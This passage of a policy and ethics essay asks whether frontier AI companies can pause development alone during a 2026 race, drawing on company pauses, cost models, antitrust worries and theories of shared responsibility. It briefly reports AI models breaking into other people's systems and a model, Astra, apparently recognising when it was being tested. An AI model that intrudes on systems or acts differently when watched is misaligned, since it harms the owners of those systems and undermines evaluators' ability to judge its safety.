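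Sacks thought the two companies could slow down out of self-interest, without much virtue. He argued that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoided models that behaved unpredictably, so trading some power for reliability was "simply good business". If the companies demanded their preferred regulations as a condition of slowing down, he wrote, it would look like blackmail. If they didn't slow down, he would conclude that they had been after regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

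This argument is a strong reply to a company that says it can't slow its own work, but it is weaker as an account of how much care the market produces. If lawsuits and customers gave companies enough reason to be careful, several of them probably would not have let their models break into other people's systems that year. Damages also lose their deterrent effect once the harm exceeds what the company is worth, and Amodei says he fears those harms most.

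Sacks's advice also runs into antitrust law, which he told the two companies to leave alone. In the post that Townhall reproduced, he wrote that the simplest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to. Either company can hold back a model on its own, but an agreement between duopolists to hold back their products is the kind of thing antitrust authorities exist to investigate, whatever the companies' motives. Amodei's essay had made a similar point more cautiously, saying that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman partly agreed with Sacks. He welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

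The companies also answered that somebody else would take the lead if they slowed down. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter saying that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

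Whether American rivals could catch up depends on whether Anthropic and OpenAI really are a duopoly. Alberto also thought that the others would find it hard to catch the two leaders. But Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google's progress that autumn gave his claim some support. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). So if Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped for a year in September, Google would probably have led by the end of it. The frontier might still have advanced more slowly without two strong competitors.

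China is the harder case. Amodei estimates that American companies are usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. By his own estimate, then, competition with China is a reason not to stop for a year or more but a poor reason to refuse a six-week pause.

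Governments were no more willing than companies to go first. President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reported, while China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. To justify his refusal, Trump would need evidence about what the other side would do, as would a company that points to its rivals. His refusal also meant that a company would lose more by slowing down, since it could no longer expect a law to slow its rivals soon afterwards. But he didn't order anyone to speed up, so his refusal doesn't excuse a company for not taking a pause that it could manage on its own.

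### What did the companies do?

OpenAI had slowed down before this argument began. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was holding back its Astra model because of its hacking abilities. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing the release of a model over cyber risks.

Later that month Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported a wider pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the pause, though it was narrower than Fortune's headline suggests. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller-scale training continued while its largest planned run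 stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI said that tightening its security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. The company took both steps without a new law, an agreement with Anthropic or an antitrust exemption.

OpenAI paused again in late September, stopping training of its most capable models after finding a weakness in its controls, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which has a section on resuming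 frontier training with stronger defences.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop when something goes wrong inside it. Whether it will wait for good evidence of safety is less clear. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that around half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Rodriguez argues that no company wants to slow down first, because every week of waiting lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. This explains well why companies don't slow down, but it doesn't establish her title's claim that they can't.

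Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, saying they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Including Google, which released four models, three of the companies that signed the White House accord in September released new frontier models within about seven weeks. The accord set no speed limit, so none of them had promised otherwise.

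The two leaders made different decisions about going public. OpenAI said it would hold off for the rest of 2026 while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. It may have had several reasons to wait, but the delay spared it questions about growth from new investors while its training runs were on hold. Anthropic filed to go public in October, six weeks after Amodei's essay, and raised $81 billion on 19 November. Before the sale, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, so its new shareholders can't fairly claim to be surprised by a costly delay.

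On 30 November Amodei published his follow-up, which included the delay in pretraining the next model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had begun to require especially sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. According to Freedom Bunker, it also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

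Amodei called for laws in the same essay. The table compares some of them with what Anthropic was already doing.

| Issue | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new frontier model helps to improve the next | 14 days, as a trial | About 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Training before security is good enough | Delayed from November to January, and longer if necessary | Authorities could block it |
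| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Employee-like access at frontier companies |
| Who decides whether a model is safe enough | Anthropic | Public agencies, with testing by them or by bodies they license |

The first row gives a rough measure of how much competition matters to Anthropic. The company thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days would be right for everybody, but it has imposed 14 days on itself. Amodei presents the 14 days as a first step, so they may not be the most Anthropic could bear. Still, Anthropic isn't yet willing to wait the other 46 to 76 days alone.

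Anthropic's delay also has to be weighed against how fast it is progressing. METR estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, but even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at its old pace. Amodei called the delay "substantial", and it is by industry standards, but Anthropic would still be moving much faster than it was in 2025.

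### What would a delay cost the leader?

In an invented example, a company's new model earns $200 million a week while it is the best on the market and $100 million a week once a rival matches it. A new generation will replace both models a year from now. If the rival catches up 12 weeks from now, the company earns $6.4 billion over the year by launching today and $5.2 billion by launching in six weeks, so the delay costs it $1.2 billion, or 19%.

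Delay costs more in a closer race. If the rival is only four weeks behind, launching today earns $5.6 billion. If the company delays six weeks, the rival launches two weeks before it. If a fifth of the company's customers leave for good in that time, it earns $80 million a week for the remaining 46 weeks, or about $3.7 billion. The delay costs $1.9 billion, about a third of what launching today would earn.

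Neither company has to close. But suppose each had promised to pay its suppliers $5 billion during the year out of these earnings. The company with the 12-week lead could still pay after the delay, while the one with the four-week lead could pay only if it launched today. Slowing down would ruin that company because of the contract it had signed. A company that wants to be able to pause therefore has to keep some cash in reserve and promise less before the race gets close.

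Anthropic could afford a six-week delay despite its enormous commitments. It has $69.8 billion of payments due within twelve months, or about $8 billion every six weeks if they are evenly spread, and the share sale alone raised ten times that much. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, the Associated Press reported. The rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, because Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own. That statement attracted a lot of attention and pushed down shares in companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, Mynavi News reported. But the rise does show that a leading company can announce a delay without frightening its shareholders away.

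The timing also made the delay cheaper. Anthropic had released frontier models only weeks before it paused further general releases, so it had new products to sell in the meantime. Holding back Fable 5.2 itself would have cost it more.

Anthropic has given up money before. In reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed several costly choices, including strict filters on biological questions, a delay to an earlier Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices had substantial costs but thinks circumstances forced several of them. The company still went on to the largest share sale on record, so costs of this size evidently didn't cripple it.

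Calvin's own list includes $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic's real worry, which that comment expresses better than talk of ruin does, is losing the influence, staff and access to the best models that come with leading. But since Amodei concedes that a company can also improve its rivals from second place, Anthropic should treat losing the lead as one more drawback and weigh it against what a longer delay would achieve.

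A delay can harm patients as well as shareholders. Amodei, whose father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying those cures by a year would lead to a great many preventable deaths. A six-week delay to one company's training run would do far less harm, especially if its rivals were working on the same medical problems. The potential deaths are a much better argument against a very long pause than anything about market share.

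### Does "ought implies can" excuse the firm?

The principle that "ought implies can", usually traced to Immanuel Kant, holds that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. A lifeguard has no duty to save a swimmer who is already sinking two miles out, because she can't reach him in time. If she could reach him but would ruin an expensive watch, she is still able to save him, and the watch matters very little compared with his life. If she would very probably drown in the attempt, most people wouldn't blame her for staying on the beach. She was physically able to dive in, but the danger to her is a strong reason not to, which has to be weighed against the swimmer's life.

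A leading AI company that could pause for six weeks and lose a fifth of a year's profit on one model is much closer to the lifeguard with the watch. It can pause, so "we can't" is not an accurate defense. It could argue that the pause would cost too much for the good it would do, but then it has to estimate that good. In the example that opens the section on incentives, a safeguard halved a 1% chance of a $1,000 billion disaster, which saved society an expected $5 billion. A six-week delay that did the same would be worth about four times the $1.2 billion it cost. If rivals would bring back most of the danger within weeks, the delay would be worth much less, and the company might be right to go ahead.

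Under this principle, no company has a duty to slow the whole industry by itself, because no single company can stop the others from training models. But people who can't do something alone can often help make it possible. The employees did this in their letter by asking for tools to slow the frontier, without assuming that the tools already existed. A company can do the same by supporting a law that binds it, or by saying in public how long it would stop if its rivals stopped as well.

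Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, another blogger who writes about AI, disagree about whether a company must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. Alexander opposes this demand, which he calls "SURA", for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Mowshowitz summarises him in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he argues, survival may depend on having people inside the companies who take the danger seriously, and telling them all to leave would lose that chance. Mowshowitz replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

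Alexander's argument would excuse some companies if he is right about the consequences, but it doesn't depend on their being unable to stop. It also applies to very few companies. Wanting careful people to stay in the industry in case a global pause fails is no reason to defend a firm that has hardly any of them. And staying in the industry doesn't require a company to go as fast as it can.

Coxon's resignation is some evidence that resigning can raise awareness. ABC News and Alberto both connect it with the rush of support for a slowdown that followed. But the July incident and the open letter had already changed the mood, and Amodei must have been thinking about his essay for more than four days, so nobody can say how much the resignation added.

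The short pauses of 2026 don't show that a company could manage a long one. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. If a company a few months ahead of its American rivals stopped for a year by itself, it would almost certainly lose its lead and might lose many of its best researchers. No leading company has tried it. The claim that a company can't slow down alone is therefore false for a pause of a few weeks. For a year, it is plausible but unproven, if it means that the company couldn't stay at the frontier.

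### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

In the opening game of the section on competition, two fast companies earned 3 each and two careful ones earned 6 each, so an agreement to be careful would double their joint profits from 6 to 12. Two petrol stations would also profit from agreeing to stop undercutting each other. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a suspicious regulator would see that phrase as a sign of collusion.

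The agreement isn't necessarily bad for everyone else just because the companies profit from it. When petrol stations fix prices, drivers pay more and get nothing in return. When AI companies agree to test their models properly, customers wait longer for new ones, but bystanders face less risk. Rodriguez points out that everyone could still use today's models, and find new uses for them, if companies stopped building stronger ones tomorrow.

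Executives who met regularly to discuss when to release models could easily move on to agreeing on prices or dividing up customers. They could also use a safety standard against a smaller competitor. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected in November that big companies with large legal teams would write the rules and "close the club behind them", Freedom Bunker reported. He added that Amodei had written pages about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

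Amodei has partial answers. His proposed laws would apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, so a start-up using another company's model would be exempt. He also says that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from negligence suits, which answers Sacks's complaint that the rules would replace product liability. Mowshowitz quotes and supports this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a company just reaching the frontier would still face rules that the leaders had helped write. And a leaked earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law, so critics have some reason to read the details of whatever the company proposes next.

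The details can also show whom a rule favours. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier. If a law copied that design, the leader would have to wait while companies behind it kept working and narrowed the gap. A leader trying to protect its position would instead choose a rule that limited everyone's rate of progress equally, which would keep companies in the same order, or one that demanded expensive paperwork from newcomers.

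The cartel objection is strongest against a private agreement, because outsiders can't easily inspect it and only its members can change it. That favors a public rule, which can be challenged in court and is made by people voters can remove. The objection also counts against Sacks's suggestion that the two companies simply agree not to build superintelligence. A cartel needs at least two members, so the objection doesn't apply to a company that slows down by itself, and no company can cite antitrust law as a reason not to pause alone.

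## How is responsibility shared when the whole market is at fault?

A company can pause its own work, but it can't by itself change the conditions that make pausing expensive. Customers move to the newest model, investors expect growth, and governments want their own countries to lead. None of them released the product that hurt somebody, but each adds to the pressure the company cites. If they all share responsibility for that pressure, the company may seem less responsible for the harm.

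### Can a race do harm with nobody at fault?

Analysts have often sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so suggest remedies for that step, such as punishing the culprit or hiring a more careful engineer. They wanted analysts to look at structure as well, meaning the environment and incentives under which people make decisions. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

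Some historians think Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped to start the First World War, because they forced governments to decide quickly, and all at once, whether to mobilise. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them.

Their AI example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

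The crash shows how competition between companies can influence a single engineer's decisions. It fits less well with the structural approach, which assumes that changing one party's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. If one team at Uber had left automatic emergency braking on, the victim would probably have lived. The pressure explains why the engineers turned it off, but they and their managers still did something wrong.

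Calling a risk "structural" can hide a firm's share of responsibility for it. In a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that the word sounds as though no person or organisation was in the wrong. By contrast, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. So a company that describes the dangers of a race as structural may be right about their causes and still give a false impression of its own part in them.

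The blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" is the best-known popular statement of the structural view. He uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god, for whatever makes people collectively do what none of them wants. One of his examples is a factory owner who would like to pay his workers more but would lose his business to cheaper rivals if he did. Whenever competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, some of them do and the others follow. They all end up worse off, in roughly the same positions relative to one another as before.

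Alexander distinguishes two kinds of competition. In the fiercer kind, anyone who refuses to make the required sacrifice disappears, while in the milder kind, people are stuck with a bad arrangement. Competition among frontier AI companies looks closer to the milder kind, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 and stayed in business.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish. It argues that making them 95% selfish would change a great deal. The figure isn't a measurement, but an example supports the point. In the opening game of the section on competition, a company gains $2 billion by skipping its safety tests, whatever its rival does. Suppose that skipping them also does $50 billion of harm to outsiders. If the company gives that harm just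 5% of the weight it gives its own profits, the harm counts as a loss of $2.5 billion, which outweighs the gain, so the company does the tests. The claim that the system leaves no room for conscience therefore assumes that people give almost no weight to harm done to others.

### The company or the people in it?

Responsibility can be unclear inside a company as well as in a market. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to ask what each official did, knew and could have done. Blaming the person at the top may fault someone who knew very little, and blaming the organisation as a whole holds no individual responsible.

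Suppose a tester reported that the chatbot from the earlier example sometimes recommended dangerous doses of medicine. A manager left the fault out of a summary, a lawyer checked only the terms of service, and the chief executive approved the launch after reading the summary. Each of the four could blame someone else. Under Thompson's approach, the manager is most to blame, but the chief executive may still be at fault for running a company where problems had to be condensed into one page.

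Blaming individuals doesn't always account for everything a company does. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a product only if the tests were good enough and the benefits justify the remaining risk.

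| | Were the tests good enough? | Do the benefits justify the risk? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each question separately and follows the results, the company launches the product even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The third sincerely believes the product is safe. But the company makes the decision, using a procedure it could have designed differently.

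List and Pettit think we can hold a group responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can assess the evidence, and controls what it does. A frontier AI company with a board, test results and a written safety policy easily meets these conditions. Blaming the company also gives its members a reason to improve its procedures.

An industry doesn't meet the conditions for moral responsibility, because it has no board, can't weigh evidence and can't decide to stop. So Side B's conclusion that the blame belongs to the race (B5) can't be literally true.

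### What is the social connection model?

The most developed account of shared responsibility comes from the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) sets out to explain why someone who buys a shirt might have any responsibility for the factory where a worker sewed it. She describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an importer, who passed the retailer's instructions to an exporter, who hired a contractor, who organised a chain of small factories and people sewing at home.

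Conditions in such factories are often terrible, and their owners have an excuse that AI companies would recognise. They say they are close to bankruptcy, rivals constantly undercut them, and they can't afford better ventilation or time off for workers. The exporters, under pressure from the famous brands, press them to deliver cheaply.

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under this model, people are responsible for a particular harm if their voluntary act caused it and they knew enough to be at fault. She keeps it for bosses who break labour law or threaten their workers, and for officials who let them. But she thinks it can't deal with what she calls structural injustice, which millions of people sustain by following normal rules. Structural injustice exists when the combined effect of many people's actions puts large groups under a constant threat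 of domination or deprivation, while giving others power over them or an abundance of resources.

Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. Finding one party guilty doesn't clear the rest. For example, convicting the thugs who beat garment workers doesn't settle what the clothing brands should do. The model also treats normal practice as open to criticism. A court would ask whether an AI company tested its chatbot less than its competitors do, while Young would also ask whether the industry's usual amount of testing is acceptable.

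The responsibility Iris Marion Young describes is mostly about the future. She observes that campaigners rarely ask for a particular sweatshop to close, because two more are likely to open elsewhere. The responsibility is also shared, since nobody can work out which part of the outcome came from which shopper or retailer. People can meet it only by acting with others. A shopper won't change a factory by giving up a brand on her own, but she can help organise a campaign that does.

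Young's account fits the AI race only partly. A company that hides a dosing fault has simply done wrong, and the liability model can handle that case. Her account better fits the larger pattern, in which a few companies expose billions of people to risks they had no say in and become very rich by doing so. Even there the fit is imperfect, because Young was thinking of people whose lives are already hard and confined, not of a small chance of catastrophe for everybody.

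Her model also has a problem with how it identifies who is responsible. Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. A bystander should save a drowning child even if he had nothing to do with the child falling in, and people who could easily help to end an injustice may have a similar duty. Some participants, such as teenagers whom brothel owners hold in debt bondage, can do nothing to change the process.

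Gunnemyr also asks, without answering, whether a shareholder loses her responsibility when she sells her shares. The same question arises for Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. If responsibility comes only from taking part, he gave up most of his by resigning. That seems wrong, because he still knew things about pretraining and about his former colleagues that few other critics did. What people can do seems a better guide to their duties than whether they still work for the company.

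### What does each party owe?

Shared responsibility can be unequal. In a 2004 talk, summarised in Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), Young proposed four guides to help people decide where to put their energy. Power is the capacity to influence the process, and privilege is the advantage someone has because of that process. According to *Responsibility for Justice*, Risse's (2011) review of her posthumous book of the same name, privilege also makes it easier to change one's habits. Anyone who would gain from a change, including victims, has an interest. Collective ability is the capacity to draw on groups that can already organise.

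The table applies the four guides to the AI race. The ratings are rough, and people who know the industry could dispute several of them.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | Great | Great | Mixed: a common rule could protect it or cost it its lead | Great, since there are only a few |
| Investors | Great for the largest, tiny for most | Great if the shares rise | Strong for those who own several rivals | Moderate |
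| Engineers | Small alone, great together | High pay, other job offers | Strong: many fear the technology | Great |
| Customers | Small, except for bulk buyers | Useful products | Strong: they suffer many of the everyday harms | Weak unless somebody organises them |
| Government | Greatest within its borders | Tax revenue, military advantage | Mixed | Strong at home, weak abroad |

The companies score highly on almost every criterion, so they should do a great deal, including supporting common rules, telling lawmakers what they know about the dangers, and helping competitors adopt good safeguards. In the discussion after Young's 2004 talk, an IBM employee said she knew of no part of her company responsible for dealing with injustice in its production. Young replied that the pressure to deal with it mostly comes from outside. Frontier AI companies have safety teams, but those teams usually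 study the company's own models. Someone also has to be responsible for how the company affects the rest of the industry.

Investors can add to the competitive pressure that AI companies later use as an excuse for releasing risky products. Strine (2025), in *Confronting AI’s Ethical Mirror Test*, argues that without strong legal limits, business leaders who want to do the right thing lose their resolve when stockholders demand that they keep up with less scrupulous competitors. Strine saw many stockholder demands as chief justice of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

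Some investors have a financial reason to support common safety standards. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of each of three rivals, and one of them rushes out a model that takes $100 billion of value from the other two. The fund gains $1 billion on one holding and loses $1 billion on the other two combined. The rush leaves it with no net gain and a share of the added risk, so it should vote for common safety standards at all three. A venture capitalist whose money is all in one company has no such reason, so needs more watching.

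Engineers have unusual power for employees because companies compete so hard to hire them. Their July open letter is close to what the social connection model requires. But signing it required little sacrifice, and they could do more together, such as refusing to work on a model until outsiders had tested it. They are also responsible, in the older sense, for their own actions. An engineer who switches off an emergency brake can't meet that responsibility by signing a letter about the industry. People who label training data for a few dollars an hour have much less responsibility, because they have little power and almost no privilege.

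Most customers can do little alone, but large buyers have more influence. Young mentions that in April 2003 Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy clothing for city staff only from manufacturers that met certain labour conditions. A city, a university or a group of hospitals could similarly refuse to buy AI products from any developer that kept its test results secret. An ordinary subscriber who wants to help would do more by pressing her employer or city to adopt such a rule than by quietly cancelling.

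A government can bind all the competitors in a country at once, which no company can do. Young describes the usual argument for labour standards in these terms, since a legal minimum lets decent employers treat workers well without fear that others will undersell them. Governments of poor countries say that they are trapped too, because investors will go elsewhere unless they keep taxes and regulation light, and Young accepts that some of them have a point. She sees no excuse for the United States, which had the means to enforce its own labour laws and often didn't.

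The same distinction makes sense for AI. A small country that regulates heavily may lose its AI companies, but the United States is home to most of the leading ones. It also influences how strictly other governments regulate. Strine points out that when Washington gives up on regulation, the European Union comes under pressure to relax its own rules so that its companies can compete.

There is some evidence that governments could make a difference. When Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to imagine that organisations and governments took pragmatic measures, the estimated chance that competition would lead to catastrophe fell from 16.6% to no more than 10%. These are opinions about two hypothetical futures, but they suggest that the experts didn't think the race was beyond human control.

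The guides give a harsher result for the woman whose face a stranger puts into a fake intimate picture. Her interest in change is as strong as anyone's, so she too shares the responsibility. According to Gunnemyr, the philosopher Carol Gould thinks this comes close to blaming victims. Young answers that victims know most about the harm, and that reformers who don't involve them often get things wrong. This is a good reason to listen to the woman but a poor reason to tell her she has a duty to campaign, since she may reasonably prefer never to speak of the picture again.

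### Does looking forward let everyone off?

Young had a practical reason for playing down blame. When campaigners accuse executives of causing sweatshops, the executives get defensive and look for someone else to accuse, which is easy because others are involved too. Young called this "blame-switching", and Guljar (2026) uses the term in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, a recent defence of Young's model. AI companies blame their rivals, the rivals blame China, and the government blames the companies.

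The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that if responsibility only concerns the future, nobody has to account for having ignored it. Suppose a company announces in 2024 that the industry needs common rules and that it will work for them, does nothing, and makes the same announcement in 2025. In 2026 it would again have a duty to do better, but under this model its past inaction would not count against it. In Gunnemyr's account of the objection, someone who puts off a responsibility for too long may deserve blame for that.

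Gunnemyr replies that Young could accept this without giving up anything important. Young's main claim was that the responsibility doesn't come from having done wrong. People can acquire a duty innocently and then be at fault for neglecting it, as parents are if they never teach their children to swim.

Some critics think that Young gave up on blame too soon. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, argue that the liability model allows more than one party to be liable. A factory owner who keeps a dangerous workshop is liable for a worker's injury, and so are the companies whose demands for fast, cheap deliveries help to keep it dangerous. Barry and Ferracioli also doubt that blame discourages people from acting. Campaigners blamed Nike by name, which seems to have made shoppers more willing to act, perhaps because they wore the shoes themselves.

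A company can bear both kinds of responsibility at once. If it knowingly released the chatbot with the dosing fault, it deserves blame and owes the patients compensation. It also shares a duty to help change an industry in which such releases are normal, for example by campaigning for better laws. Meeting one of these obligations doesn't meet the other.

Guljar proposes a way to join the two, which he calls transformative sanction. Such a penalty aims to disrupt the harmful arrangement and isn't justified by the idea that somebody deserves to suffer. For AI, a regulator might make a company that skipped its tests pay for a public laboratory that tests everybody's models. But courts could punish a company because doing so would help reformers, rather than for what it did, so a penalty this large should still require proof of fault.

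### What does a firm that blames the race owe?

A company that feels trapped by the race should be looking for a way out, and the guide about power implies that the strongest companies should try hardest. Looking for a way out doesn't make a risky release acceptable, but a company that fails to look loses part of its excuse. A company that obstructs efforts to fix the problem can't blame others when those efforts are slow.

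In the opening game, each company earns $3 billion when both go fast and $6 billion when a fine keeps both careful. A trapped company should therefore be willing to pay up to $3 billion for a law that imposes the fine. Each would prefer the other to pay for the lobbying, but $100 million buys a great deal of it, so even a company that paid for all of it would come out far ahead.

Suppose one of the companies spends the $100 million on defeating the law. It may think that the law is badly written, or that it wouldn't bind a foreign rival. These can be good reasons, and a company that has them should be able to name a law it would support instead. But it may also expect to win the race and earn $8 billion, in which case the race is an opportunity for that company rather than a trap.

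### Have the companies tried to change the race?

Strine recalls that major AI companies asked for regulation at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2023, and that leaders of both parties seemed open to it at the time. The first serious attempt came a year later, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive models.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with the risks the bill addressed, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against it. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

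Anthropic took a middle position. In July it said it would support the bill only with changes, and lawmakers then made several that it had asked for. One stopped the state's attorney general from suing over careless safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. In August Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

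California tried again with SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to be open about their safety practices. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted similar European or federal commitments. Meta set up a California political fund to support candidates who favoured light regulation of AI, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on it.

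The fight over New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, became more personal. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In November the fund chose its first target, Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the act and was running for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Two months later Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who want stronger safeguards.

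In Washington the main question was whether to stop the states from regulating AI. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that AI companies get relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Strine reports that 40 state and territorial attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, and describes the industry as using the moment to avoid both advance regulation and later liability. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

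OpenAI's record on these bills is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race leaves it no choice. Preferring one federal law to fifty state laws is reasonable, and a company that said so while pressing hard for a strict federal law would pass the test. But the exchange OpenAI proposed in March 2025 would have replaced binding rules with voluntary ones, which don't protect a company that fears careless rivals. Its position has since shifted somewhat, as it has endorsed the employees' letter and welcomed a federal framework. Meta's record is worse because its safety policy relies on what other companies have released, while it spends money opposing rules that would apply to all of them.

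Anthropic does best, but its record has gaps. It supported SB 1047 late and cautiously, after helping to remove the power that would have let the state act before a disaster. It endorsed SB 53, which requires much of what it was already doing. Its leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden much state law, although it had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. This may not be a contradiction, since replacing state laws with a strong federal one is different from simply removing them, but anyone judging the company has to consider its draft legislation as well as its essays.

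### Do the rules just protect the leaders?

A critic could see Anthropic's support for regulation as the most self-interested conduct of all. In October 2025 David Sacks accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, and almost a year later he warned both it and OpenAI about the same thing in the exchange over slowing down. The argument is that big companies can afford lawyers and safety teams, so rules hurt them less than they hurt start-ups. The rules also reassure customers and make the companies' products seem powerful.

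Amodei replied that month that SB 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. This is a fair answer about start-ups, but it is less reassuring for a company with $600 million in revenue that is trying to catch up and would have to write the kind of reports Anthropic already publishes. A company shows little willingness to sacrifice anything when it supports a rule requiring what it already does. Support for a rule that would slow it down, such as the mandatory waits Amodei proposed in November 2026, is much better evidence.

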